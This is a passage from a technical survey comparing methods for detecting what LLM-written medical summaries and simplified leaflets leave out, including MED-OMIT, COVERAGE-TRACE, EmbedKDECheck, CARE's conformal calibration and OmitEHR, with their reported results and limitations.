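In one example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure had felt tired and dizzy for months. The summary left out her low hemoglobin (weight 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three facts weighted 0.1 each: a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers, and that she had no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat at night. The weights add up to 1.8, and more than half of that comes from the low hemoglobin, which was the reason for her appointment. Hemoglobin is a blood protein that carries oxygen, so a shortage could explain her tiredness.

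A leaflet has no diagnosis, but the patient's decisions could be used instead. The doctor's agreement is the only fact that permits use with warfarin, so it would score 1. The six-hour interval and the daily limit both guard against an overdose, so each would score at least 1/2. That seems a sensible way to treat a fact the rewrite nearly implies.

The weights did little to distinguish the eight models that Schumacher and colleagues tested. GPT-4's summaries omitted an average of 3.7 facts, while those of Llama 2, the weakest model, omitted 9.8. Dividing each model's average total weight by its average number of omissions gives between 0.63 and 0.66 for every model, and ranking the models by total weight gives the same order as counting their omissions. One would expect a better summarizer to drop mostly trivia. Perhaps these models didn't, or perhaps taking the highest of so many scores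 gives most facts similar weights.

### Agreement with doctors

Three doctors checked GPT-4's judgments on 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with 80% of its judgments about whether the summary omitted a fact, and with 89.3% of its judgments about how important the fact was.

The doctors answered four questions about each fact, and GPT-4 had filled in some of the answers beforehand, which the doctors could change. The paper is inconsistent about which ones. According to one passage, GPT-4 filled in every answer except the one on omission. According to the instructions given to the doctors, it filled in the first three, which include omission but not importance. Either way, for one of the two agreement rates, omission or importance, the doctors were confirming or correcting an existing answer, which usually raises agreement.

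The scoring of partial omissions also conflicts with the strict rule. The doctors could answer that a summary "partially" included a fact, and the analysis counted this as agreement when GPT-4 had marked the fact as included. In 35 cases, GPT-4 marked a fact as omitted and a doctor chose "partially", which the strict rule would count as agreement.

The doctors were fairly consistent with each other. On a separate set of 51 facts, all three agreed on omission for 82% and on importance for 78%. Kappa for each pair of doctors was 0.70 to 0.74 on omission, well above the 0.50 in InfoLossQA for whether a rewrite already answered a question. Some of the remaining disagreement arose from facts that should have been split further. For example, one fact was that a patient had "dizziness and light-headedness", but the summary mentioned only the light-headedness. GPT-4 and two doctors marked the fact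 as omitted, and the third doctor chose "partially".

None of these figures measures recall. The doctors judged facts from GPT-4's list, so any fact that GPT-4 failed to extract from the conversation could not appear in the omissions or the evaluation.

### When the simulated diagnosis is wrong

MED-OMIT's importance score is only as reliable as GPT-4's list of possible conditions. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip to Vermont could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, an infection that ticks carry. If GPT-4 doesn't include Lyme disease, the trip supports no condition on the list and scores 0.1. The omission then ranks at the bottom with the cheeseburgers, although it could have led the doctor to the right diagnosis. The uniqueness score doesn't help, because it protects evidence only for conditions already on the list.

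GPT-4 writes the differential diagnosis from the conversation, not the summary, so a gap in the summary can't distort it. But a model can make the same mistake when it writes the summary and when it rates the facts. For example, a model that doesn't connect a hiking trip with tiredness may treat the trip as small talk both times. Having a different model produce the diagnosis would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar texts may well overlook the same rare illnesses. The agreement study provides little evidence about this problem, because the doctors could see GPT-4's diagnosis list when they rated importance.

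Even when the diagnosis is correct, a score tied to diagnosis undervalues facts that matter only for treatment, which is also based on the subjective section. For example, the fact that a patient takes warfarin does nothing to explain a sore knee, so it would score low, but it determines which painkillers are safe.

MED-OMIT also relies on GPT-4 to estimate a fact's effect on the diagnosis, based on the finished list of possible conditions, instead of measuring the effect directly. A more direct test would delete the fact from the conversation, produce the diagnosis again and compare the two lists. This would catch wrong estimates, but a model's list can also change between runs by chance. A fact the patient mentioned twice would seem not to matter if only one mention were deleted, and the comparison would not reveal a condition missing from both lists.

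### Entailment, questions and judges

An entry also depends on whether the rewrite covers the fact, which MED-OMIT leaves to an LLM judge. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) also uses a judge, which receives one atomic fact at a time from the conclusions of a medical review and decides whether an AI-written conclusion supports it. The InfoLossQA pipeline uses an entailment test instead. A program can also turn the fact into a question, answer it from each text and compare the answers. For "How many people feel sick?", the source gives 31 in 412 and the rewrite gives only "some people", so the figure is missing.

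*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of finding what information in a set of background texts is missing from an answer to a user's question. Each method lists the statements the answer covers and the ones it misses.

The entailment method splits the background texts and the answer into atomic statements, drops those that have little to do with the user's question, and has a language model classify the relation between pairs of statements. With R statements in the answer and C in the background texts, it needs 2RC + C(C − 1) comparisons. The leaflet has nine claims and its rewrite has about five, so a text of five sentences needs about 162 comparisons. The comparisons within the source identify repeated claims. They also help shorten the list, because any missing statement that follows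 from a more specific one can be dropped. If "Adults may take one 200 mg tablet" is on the list, "Each tablet contains 200 mg" doesn't need its own entry.

The question-answering method compares only answers to the same question, so it takes far fewer steps. The third method, which Dejl and colleagues call *end-to-end*, gives a model everything at once and asks for both lists.

They ran all three with five open models on two datasets of contradictory texts. In one dataset, two Wikipedia passages give different answers to a question, and people have labelled whether a response uses both passages, one or neither. A completeness score matches the label if it is 1 for both, between 0 and 1 for one, or 0 for neither. They also checked 50 pairs of lists by hand.

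| Method | Best average match with the labels | Variation between models (standard deviation) | Lists fully correct in the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Below both other methods with every model | Not stated | 48% |
| Question answering | 0.81 | 0.009 | 66% |
| End-to-end | 0.85 | 0.044 | 88% |

The entailment method mostly failed by misjudging whether the answer covered a statement, probably because it compared statements without their context. Question answering made fewer such mistakes but often missed relevant statements or listed the same one twice. The end-to-end method had the fewest errors, though its accuracy depended more on the choice of model. In longer texts, it sometimes failed to match a statement with its paraphrase.

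This may not contradict the evidence that models do better with a list of facts to check, because the end-to-end prompt is more specific than an open question about what is missing. Its instructions are to identify each relevant piece of information, reason step by step, and write out what the answer covers and what it lacks. The model therefore does something close to claim-level alignment within one reply, with the full text in view.

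The result may not hold for long documents or complete omission lists. The passages were short, and a language model had summarized them before the comparison to save computing, so none of the methods could report anything the summary had dropped. The end-to-end lists were also coarser. When Dejl and colleagues scored answers to 500 questions from an online forum, the most complete model covered 83% of the relevant statements by the end-to-end method and 71% by question answering. They attribute the difference to the finer detail of the questions. If so, the end-to-end list would miss more of the small omissions.

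The meaning of "entails" also varies from one prompt to another. In one worked example in the entailment prompt, Sarah has been reading a new book every night, which supposedly entails that she enjoys it. By that standard, "one tablet every six hours" would entail a limit of four a day, so the list would leave out a daily limit that the rewriter had cut. Anyone who wants it listed has to give the model a stricter definition.

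### Embedding density

Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, looked for a method cheap enough to run inside a French hospital, where privacy rules make it difficult to send records to an outside model. Their program, EmbedKDECheck, doesn't extract claims. It turns every word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places words with related meanings close together, and measures how crowded the summary's words make each region of that space. If the summary has n words with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the density at a point x is

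f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

where K is a bell-shaped function that is largest at zero. A source word far from every summary word has a low density. Its omission score is the lowest density at any summary word divided by the density at the source word, so a score above 1 means that the source word is more isolated than anything in the summary. The highest score of any word becomes the score for the whole summary.

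In the paper's example, the source reports that a patient had a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) and no infection afterwards, and the summary contains only "The patient underwent surgery." Both "hepatectomy" and "infection" are in sparse regions, and the program flags them.

On the leaflet, "store" would probably stand out in the same way, and perhaps "doctor" would too. The daily limit probably would not, because its words have close neighbours in the rewrite, a problem DiffAlign shares. The method also cannot distinguish "Do not take it with warfarin" from "Take it with warfarin" if the rest of the text contains a "not".

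EmbedKDECheck told complete summaries from incomplete ones with an F1 of 0.91, using only a laptop processor. A GPT-4 judge scored 0.80 and raised many more false alarms. The test was easy, though, because the researchers made the incomplete summaries by removing about half the sentences from each report before GPT-4 summarized it. They explain that removing fewer sentences often left only minor omissions or none, but a rewriter that drops one exception makes that kind of small cut. When Karkehabadi and colleagues tried an English adaptation on summaries that lacked a single fact, it did no better than guessing. The adaptation may account for part of the drop, since the original embeddings came partly from the French hospital's own texts.

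### COVERAGE-TRACE and likelihood change

Karkehabadi and colleagues built their own method, COVERAGE-TRACE, on a different idea. Changing a fact in the source should make a summary a less plausible result if the summary contains that fact, and should make little difference if it doesn't.

A language model can measure this because it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program gives it the source X and a request for a summary, then feeds in the finished summary S one token at a time and records the probability of each. Averaging the logarithms over the summary's T tokens gives

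ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

The program then replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative to get X′, leaves the summary unchanged, and calculates the drop:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

It repeats this for up to three alternatives and averages the drops. The omission score is −Δ, so a summary with a smaller average drop gets a higher score.

Suppose the program changes "six hours" in the leaflet to "eight hours". The rewrite still has "every six hours", and the probability of "six" might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Its logarithm would drop by about 2.2, giving a Δ of 0.09 if the rewrite has 25 tokens. Changing the storage temperature to 10 °C should leave Δ near zero, because no word in the rewrite depends on it. Because Δ is averaged over all tokens, the same fall in a 500-token summary would give a Δ of only 0.004, so a threshold that suits short rewrites may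 not suit long ones.

The test set has 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contains a chosen fact, and the other is the same summary with that fact removed. The scores are *AUROC* values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen summary without its fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary with its fact. Random guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

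| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| COVERAGE-TRACE, average over all alternatives | 0.764–0.825 |
| COVERAGE-TRACE, one alternative | 0.713–0.779 |
| Fact deleted from the source instead of replaced | 0.731–0.787 |
| Alternatives shuffled between examples | 0.533–0.553 |
| Unrelated passage deleted | 0.493–0.527 |
| One alternative, adjusted for paraphrase (76 pairs) | 0.591–0.624 |
| Entailment model that compares the summary with the fact | 0.640 |
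| EmbedKDECheck, English adaptation | 0.501 |

Shuffling the alternatives or deleting an unrelated passage brought the score close to chance, so the method responds to the chosen fact rather than to any change in the source. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it with one alternative, and would avoid the need to invent alternatives.

The entailment model was the best of the text-only methods, but the comparison didn't include a strong current LLM judge asked about the chosen fact. COVERAGE-TRACE's lead over 0.640 therefore doesn't show that it would beat a careful prompt to a newer model. COVERAGE-TRACE also requires the model's probabilities for a text the user supplies, which many commercial models don't provide, and someone still has to choose the facts to test.

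A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers adjusted for paraphrase. They replaced words in the source with others of the same meaning, measured how much the summary's likelihood fell, and subtracted that from the effect of changing the fact. The AUROC fell to about 0.6, compared with 0.713 to 0.779 for a single alternative without the adjustment. Four pairs had no usable paraphrase, but the drop is still large. Much of the signal evidently comes from words that the summary shares with the source. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. A simplified text shares fewer words with its source than an ordinary summary does, so the method would probably do worse on a leaflet where "nausea" has become "feel sick".

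The method had mixed results with vague wording. It correctly ranked a summary with "nearly three quarters" above one with "a large share", and "six years" above "several years", but it failed on "two years" against "several years". Changing 31 of 412 patients to "some people" in the leaflet loses the same kind of detail.

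## CARE and OmitEHR: flagging source sentences for a reviewer

EmbedKDECheck and COVERAGE-TRACE produce scores, so someone has to pick a cutoff to turn them into an omission list. A strict cutoff gives a short list that misses real omissions, while a lenient one gives a list almost as long as the source. CARE, which Bedi and colleagues released in June 2026, sets its cutoffs to keep the average share of missed omissions below a stated limit. OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, has no such limit, but it uses a less demanding method to decide what is important, learning from summaries that clinicians wrote.

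CARE and OmitEHR both give each source sentence one score for importance and another for coverage, then show a reviewer the sentences that are important and uncovered. Neither system writes entries in its own words. The reviewer is usually a clinician who has to approve an AI draft and can add what is missing.

### Two scores for each sentence

In CARE, a fairly cheap model (GPT-5-mini) rates every source sentence for importance ("essential", "relevant" or "not relevant") and coverage ("covered", "partial" or "omitted"). The three answers on each scale count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The model gives each rating five times, and CARE averages the results. It then subtracts the coverage score from 1 to get a non-coverage score, so a likely omission scores high on both importance and non-coverage.

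Here are invented scores for the leaflet. The last column shows which sentences a labeller with both texts counted as true omissions.

| Source sentence | Importance | Non-coverage | True omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dose and tablet strength | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| 2. Daily limit | 1.0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 3. Warfarin | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4. Nausea | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| 5. Storage | 0.3 | 1.0 | Yes |

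CARE flags a sentence if its importance is at least τ and its non-coverage is at least γ. With both thresholds at 0.5, it would flag only the daily limit. With τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.4, it would flag every sentence except the first, catching all three omissions but also raising one false alarm.

The *loss* measures how badly a pair of thresholds does on one document:

loss = (true omissions that the program did not flag) / (all true omissions)

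The first pair has a loss of 2/3 on the leaflet, and the second has a loss of 0. A document with no true omissions has a loss of 0 whatever the program flags. Bedi and colleagues want thresholds that keep the expected loss, the average over all documents of the same kind, at or below a target α. They set α at 15% for most of their tests.

### Setting one threshold

With a single threshold, a known method would do. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n *calibration documents*, for which someone has already labelled the right answers. They compute the average loss R̂ on those documents at each possible threshold. They then choose the threshold with the shortest list that still satisfies

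(n × R̂ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next document, whose actual loss is still unknown. With 99 calibration documents and a 15% target, the average loss on them can be at most 14/99, or about 14.1%.

To prove this, suppose the next document were already labelled and someone chose the threshold from all n + 1 documents so that their average loss was at most α. If the documents come in random order, the new one is no more likely to have a high loss than any other, so its expected loss is also at most α. The real threshold is at least as cautious, because it is calculated as if the new document had the highest possible loss, so the same limit applies. In one test, the method limited the share of polyp pixels that a program missed in medical images to an average of 9.87% over 1,000 trials, against a target of 10%.

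This argument assumes that the loss never rises as the list gets longer, which is true of omissions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a weaker condition is enough, roughly that adding or removing one document hardly changes the result, but CARE doesn't need this extension. Bedi and colleagues use the one-threshold method for CARE's second feature, which flags invented sentences in the summary.

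### Why two thresholds have to be set together

Calibrating the importance threshold first, then adding a coverage threshold to shorten the list, does not account for the loss the second threshold can add. A second filter can only take sentences off the list, so it can raise the loss but never lower it. On the leaflet, an importance threshold of 0.3 alone flags all five sentences, so the loss is 0. Adding a non-coverage threshold of 0.5 removes the first sentence, which is useful because the rewrite conveys most of it, but it also removes the warfarin sentence, and the loss rises to 1/3.

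When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance filter to a 15% target and then added an uncalibrated coverage filter, the average loss ranged from 18.8% to 49.8% across their five datasets. On summaries of hospital stays, the program missed half of the omissions, even though the calibration was valid for the importance filter alone.

The filters can be calibrated separately if each gets half of the allowance. An omission missing from the final list must have failed at least one filter, so if each filter loses at most 7.5%, the two together lose at most 15%. Separate calibration usually produces a longer list. On medical conversations, it flagged 64.7% of the source, compared with 29.3% for thresholds that Bedi and colleagues calibrated together. On short radiology reports, it flagged less, 15.4% compared with 26.4%.

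Calibrating the two thresholds together leaves no obvious best choice, because pairs can't always be ordered from cautious to lax as the values of a single threshold can. The pairs (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3), for example, may flag different sentences, and neither is clearly more cautious. CARE considers 21 values of each threshold, or 441 pairs. If someone tries all of them on the calibration documents and picks the one that meets the target with the shortest list, that pair may have met the target by luck.

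### The fixed-sequence test

CARE uses a method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) to account for luck. For each pair of thresholds, the program first assumes that the expected loss is above the target. It then calculates a *p-value*, an upper limit on the probability of getting results at least as good as those on the calibration documents if that assumption were true. The pair passes if its p-value is at most 5%.

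Testing many pairs this way isn't safe. If N pairs are all bad and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, following the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). For 20 bad pairs, that is 64%. The standard correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. This is safe but very demanding, since each of CARE's 441 pairs would have to pass at about the 0.01% level.

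The fixed-sequence test avoids the correction:

1. Before looking at any results, put the pairs in order. CARE starts with (0, 0), which flags the entire source, and proceeds by increasing τ + γ.
2. Test the first pair at the full 5% level. If it passes, go on to the next.
3. Stop at the first pair that fails. Every pair before it has passed.
4. Of the pairs that passed, use the one with the shortest average list.

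The program stops at the first pair that fails, so it can pass a bad pair only if it passes the first bad pair in the order. The chance of that is at most 5%. With 95% confidence, then, all the pairs that passed are good, and the program can choose any of them in step 4. If no pair passes, CARE flags the whole source, so it misses nothing.

The order doesn't affect the guarantee, but it affects the length of the list, because one failure ends the search even if better pairs come later. Bedi and colleagues compared CARE with a search that covered all 441 pairs but gave no guarantee. CARE's lists were 8% to 9% longer on the three datasets with long documents, 58% longer on conversations and two and a half times as long on radiology reports.

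### Why a 15% target needs 19 documents

The p-value comes from two general bounds on averages. If the average loss R̂ on n calibration documents is below α, the first bound is

exp(−n × h), where h = R̂ ln(R̂/α) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − α))

The quantity h grows as R̂ falls further below the target. The second bound uses the binomial distribution, and CARE takes whichever is smaller.

The best possible result is a loss of zero on every document, which gives h = −ln(1 − α) and a p-value of (1 − α)ⁿ. The same number can be derived directly. The loss on a document is never more than 1, so if the expected loss is above 15%, more than 15% of documents must have some loss. The chance that n documents in a row have none is then below 0.85ⁿ, which is 0.054 for 18 documents and 0.046 for 19. Passing the 5% test therefore takes at least 19 documents.

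So no pair can pass with fewer than 19 labelled documents, however well it performs. By the same formula, a 10% target needs 29 documents and a 5% target needs 59. If the program had to divide the 5% error probability among 441 tests, even the 15% target would need 56 documents instead of 19.

Nineteen documents is a bare minimum, because the program has to catch every omission in all of them. With more documents, it can miss some. To certify a 15% target, the loss on the calibration documents has to be about 6% or lower with 86 documents, and about 11% or lower with 350. Larger calibration sets therefore allow stricter thresholds and shorter lists. For hospital stays with about 115 source sentences, CARE flagged 99 of them after calibration on 25 documents, 79 after 100 and 71 after 350.

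### How long the lists were

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. A stronger model, GPT-5, labelled the true omissions. The researchers split each dataset at random into calibration and test documents 100 times and averaged the results.

| Kind of source | Sentences per source | Share of source flagged | Average loss | Documents with a missed omission |
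|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29.3% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| Notes from hospital stays | 115 | 62.0% | 10.4% | 63.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% |
| Complete sets of discharge notes | 359 | 65.7% | 9.1% | 93.6% |

The average loss was below 15% in every case, as the method guarantees. But a reviewer of a biomedical article would have to read 122 of its 169 sentences, which saves little over reading the whole article. For the complete discharge notes, about 19% of the 236 sentences on the list repeated something already on it, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next. Merging the copies would shorten the list without losing content.

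Most entries on these lists are false alarms. In a sample of 16 hospital stays, GPT-5 labelled about 15% of the source sentences as true omissions. If that is typical, the precision of a list containing 62% of the source is at most about 25%. The guarantee covers only recall, so it doesn't limit false alarms.

When the scores separate omitted sentences from the rest less well, calibration compensates by flagging more of the source. On the conversations, Qwen3.5-4B, a small local model, met the same target as GPT-5-mini but had to flag 83.5% of the source, compared with 29.3%.

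It also determines which score has more influence on the selection. For radiology reports, the chosen importance threshold was only 0.05, so coverage decided nearly the whole selection. For conversations and both kinds of hospital record, the non-coverage threshold was 0.05. A single "partial" among five answers gives a score of 0.1, so coverage kept a sentence off those lists only if all five answers were "covered". Such a low threshold helps catch oversimplifications. It would catch the leaflet's warfarin sentence if the model marked it "partial" even once in five tries because of the missing exception.

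Accounting for coverage still shortened the lists. Bedi and colleagues also tried selecting sentences by importance alone, adapting a method from *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), which builds summaries that keep a chosen share of the important sentences. Lists made this way were 1.1 to 2.3 times as long as CARE's because they had to include every important sentence, even those the summary already conveyed.

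### What the guarantee leaves open

A limit on the average loss allows bad results on individual documents. Suppose 85 of 100 leaflets have no true omissions and the other 15 have one each. A program that flagged nothing would miss every omission but still meet the target, because its loss would be 0 on the 85 leaflets and 1 on the other 15, for an average of 15%.

CARE did far better than that on average, but its results varied widely. It missed no omissions in most of the conversations, but missed all of them in the worst 1%, which typically had only one omission to find. In long documents, CARE rarely missed a large share of the omissions but often missed at least one. It failed to flag at least one true omission in 94% of the complete sets of discharge notes, so a reviewer can't take the absence of a flag as evidence that the summary includes a particular fact.

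Like recall, the loss counts all omissions equally. The method could use a loss that weights omissions by severity, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights.

The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels of what was omitted. GPT-5 judged importance with the help of one human-written summary of the same source. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. On hospital stays, GPT-5 agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.80, against 0.85). On conversations, the figures were 0.66 and 0.72. When Bedi and colleagues recalculated CARE's loss on those conversations using the clinicians' labels, it was 6.7% for one clinician and 21.0% for the other, which is above the target. Both percentages are rough because the comparison used only 15 conversations.

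GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also come from the same family and may miss the same facts. If both rate a fact as trivial, CARE won't flag it, and the miss won't count as a loss. A hospital can avoid this dependence by calibrating on labels from its own clinicians. At a 15% target, it could start with a few dozen documents.

Finally, CARE's guarantee holds only if the calibration documents resemble the ones it will process. Thresholds from one dataset still kept the loss at or below 15% on another in 19 of 20 combinations, and the exception was 15.5%, but this was due to the safety margin in the test. A pharmacy that wanted lists for medicine leaflets would need to label some leaflets for calibration.

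### The 75 clinician reviews

The CARE paper tested its flags with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper. Each clinician reviewed 25 AI summaries of conversations or hospital stays. For each summary, they highlighted important source sentences that it lacked, then edited it. A randomly chosen 37 of the 75 reviews came with CARE's flags.

| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
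| True omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| True omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| True omissions that CARE flagged | None shown | 56.7% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The main result is the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, but an omission counted as found whenever CARE flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose by only about ten points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). They highlighted just over half of the sentences that CARE had flagged. The edited summaries also show little sign that the flags helped. By GPT-5's count, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without them.

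The gain also varied widely between clinicians. Two went from 70% and 63% to 84% each, and the third went from 20% to 68%. Flags may therefore help most when a reviewer would otherwise miss a lot.

The study used flags from an earlier version of CARE, and they caught only 56.7% of the true omissions. It therefore tested the idea of showing flags more than it tested the calibrated thresholds. A complete list of the kind in the previous table would have caught more omissions, but it would also have given the clinicians more to read and might have changed the review time.

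Precision was low for both CARE and the clinicians. By GPT-5's labels, 17.7% of the sentences CARE flagged were true omissions, as were 15.2% of those the clinicians highlighted. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review. Experts seem unlikely to have been wrong five times out of six, so they probably had a broader idea of what a summary should contain than the labels reflect.

### OmitEHR: importance from past summaries

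Judging importance is the most expensive part of CARE. For a complete set of discharge notes, it accounted for about 72 of the 87 cents spent checking each summary. The judgments are also debatable, since they depend on how a model interprets a short definition of "essential". MED-OMIT has a similar weakness, because it derives importance from a model's simulated diagnosis.

Lin and colleagues reasoned that hospitals already have millions of such judgments. When a patient goes home, a clinician writes a *brief hospital course*, an account of the stay. Whatever the clinician included was presumably important. The team collected 5,000 stays with summaries written before LLMs were widely used, and GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million source sentences with the clinician's summary. It labelled 5.9% as directly stated, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as absent. The labelling cost $678,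 and no person had to mark what was important.

They then trained a small language model to predict, from the notes alone, whether a clinician would include a sentence. It also takes into account where the sentence stands, what kind of note it comes from, how often it recurs and what the other sentences contain. Checking a new AI summary takes three steps:

1. The trained model scores all the source sentences.
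2. The program keeps the 100 highest-scoring sentences, without duplicates.
3. An LLM checks those 100 against the AI summary, and the absent ones become the list, most important first.

The LLM judges only part of the record, so its share of the cost hardly grows with the length of the hospital stay. A check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents, depending on the LLM. Having the same LLM score every sentence for importance cost about six times as much.

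The team chose sentences over extracted facts because splitting text into sentences gives the same result every time and keeps the clinician's wording, and anyone can check the result against the notes. Extracting atomic claims would require an LLM to read every note, which is costly, and the LLM could drop or change details. For example, if the extractor turned the leaflet's third sentence into "Do not take it with warfarin", the exception would disappear before the check for omissions began.

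OmitEHR passes only the top 100 sentences to the LLM, so an omission ranked lower can't appear on the list. On 750 test stays, the top 100 included only 52% of the sentences that the clinician's summary had reflected, while the top 200 included 76% and the top 400 included 92%. The loss of content is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because several sentences in the notes may hold the same fact. Still, a hospital that uses OmitEHR chooses the limit without knowing what recall it will give, whereas CARE uses a target recall to set the length of the list.

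### The blinded comparison

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with an otherwise identical program in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 stays, and each program listed its ten top-ranked omissions for each summary. Two clinicians, who didn't know which program had produced which list, independently judged whether each listed omission was real and clinically meaningful.

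| Result, out of ten candidates per summary | OmitEHR | LLM scores importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The gap is widest under the stricter rule, where OmitEHR found about four times as many omissions. Its lead came from its lower-ranked candidates, since at least one clinician confirmed its first choice in 48% of cases, against 52% for the other program. The clinicians usually rejected its candidates because the information was unimportant (82% of rejected candidates), and less often because the summary already covered it (37%). Judging importance therefore remains harder than judging whether the summary already covers something, even for a model trained on thousands of examples.

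The second program had no calibrated thresholds, so it isn't CARE, and the comparison doesn't rank the two systems. The comparison measures only precision, because nobody read the full records to count what both programs had missed. The candidates also included no decoys, such as sentences the summary plainly covered, so we can't tell how readily the clinicians said yes. Another model wrote a short background note for each candidate. It was told to explain what the summary did not state, but not to give a verdict. These notes could make any candidate look more like an omission, though both programs had them.

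A separate test gives some reason for caution about what caused the gap. The trained model ranked important sentences slightly better than an LLM did when scored against GPT-5-mini's labels (AUROC 0.828 vs. 0.806). On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, the LLM scored higher (0.857 vs. 0.820), but that difference could be due to chance. The blinded review is better evidence for OmitEHR than these scores, because clinicians assessed the omissions directly.

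### What past summaries can't teach

A model that learns from clinicians' inclusion decisions treats whatever they left out as unimportant, but they sometimes leave things out for other reasons. Discharge summaries have separate sections for medication lists and follow-up appointments, so the narrative often omits them. A sentence about a follow-up scan may then get a low score even though the patient badly needs the scan. Clinicians also forget things and run out of time, and the training data doesn't show which omissions were deliberate.

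If leaflet writers routinely cut exceptions such as "unless your doctor has agreed", a model trained on their leaflets would learn that such exceptions don't belong there. It would then rank the exception low when an AI system made the same cut. The model would also be slow to recognize newly important facts. After a warning about a newly discovered drug interaction, it would need new examples before it ranked the interaction highly, because clinicians hadn't mentioned that combination in the old summaries. All of OmitEHR's examples come from internal medicine at one hospital, so the model also learned that hospital's local customs.

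"Never flag" is too strong for short texts. The leaflet has only five sentences, so all of them would be in the top 100 and reach the coverage check, and past habits could change only their order. In a record of 580 sentences, however, the program never checks sentences ranked below the top 100.

CARE is less prone to this problem because its judge uses written criteria, which a hospital can change quickly. But its calibration labels depend on a human-written reference summary, so a fact that the summary's writer habitually ignored is unlikely to be labeled a true omission.

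The two systems could be combined, though nobody seems to have tested this. CARE's calibration works with any score, so OmitEHR's importance score could replace the compute-intensive one. The result would still have a limit on missed omissions, but if the labels also came from past summaries, the limit wouldn't apply to anything clinicians had customarily left out. A simple safeguard is to flag sentences about maximum doses, drug interactions and the like by rule, whatever their scores. This would lengthen the list a little, but CARE's guarantee would still hold because extra flags can only lower the loss.

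## How much text each entry should cover

CARE and OmitEHR show a reviewer whole source sentences, while MED-OMIT lists single facts and a diff program lists words, so the same cuts can produce a long list or a short one. Here is the leaflet's omission list at four entry sizes.

| Size of entry | Entries | Entry for the lost warfarin exception | What the list hides | How to check an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
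| Words | 36 | "unless", "your", "doctor", "has", "agreed" | Which of the words matter | Run a diff program |
| Atomic claims | 5 | "A doctor can agree to use with warfarin." | How one claim depends on another | Ask whether the rewrite conveys the claim |
| Source sentences | 5 | The whole warfarin sentence | Which part of the sentence is missing | Compare each part of the sentence with the rewrite |
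| Topics ("dose details, side-effect figures, storage") | 3 | None | The lost details, and small losses on other topics | Go through everything in the source on that topic |

The list of words contains 36 of the leaflet's 50 words, even if the program pairs the sentences correctly first. Joining neighbouring words reduces the list to seven stretches, but one of those is "may", which isn't a loss.

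The list of claims and the list of sentences are the same length only because each sentence of the leaflet happens to have lost one claim. The sentence entry for the dose repeats the age group, the dose and the interval, which the rewrite kept, so the reader has to compare the texts to find that "200 mg" was cut. Sentences do keep the source's wording, which is partly why Lin and colleagues chose them.

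The topic list is the quickest to read, but it leaves out the warfarin exception because the rewrite still mentions warfarin. Adding "use with warfarin" as a fourth topic would barely help, because a patient who saw the ban in the rewrite still couldn't tell that an exception was missing.

### Partial losses inside a sentence

Fact-checkers face a similar problem when a sentence is partly true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split AI-written biographies into atomic facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Some earlier systems had a label for partial support, but Min and colleagues point out that its definition can be subjective and lead to low agreement. CARE and OmitEHR both depend on such a middle label.

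Without such a label, a checker may accept the whole sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a statement with several parts was not split up, the model tended to accept all of it on evidence for only some of the parts. A checker could easily make the same mistake with the warfarin sentence, since the rewrite contains its first six words.

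Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) show in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* how much a sentence-level check can miss. SAFE, one of several programs they tested for extracting claims from AI-written answers, extracted something from 99.5% of the sentences that contained a factual claim. But its claims covered only 87.4% of the separate pieces of checkable information. An LLM judge labelled whether each piece was covered, and the researchers agreed with 97% of its labels in a sample.

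### No natural smallest claim

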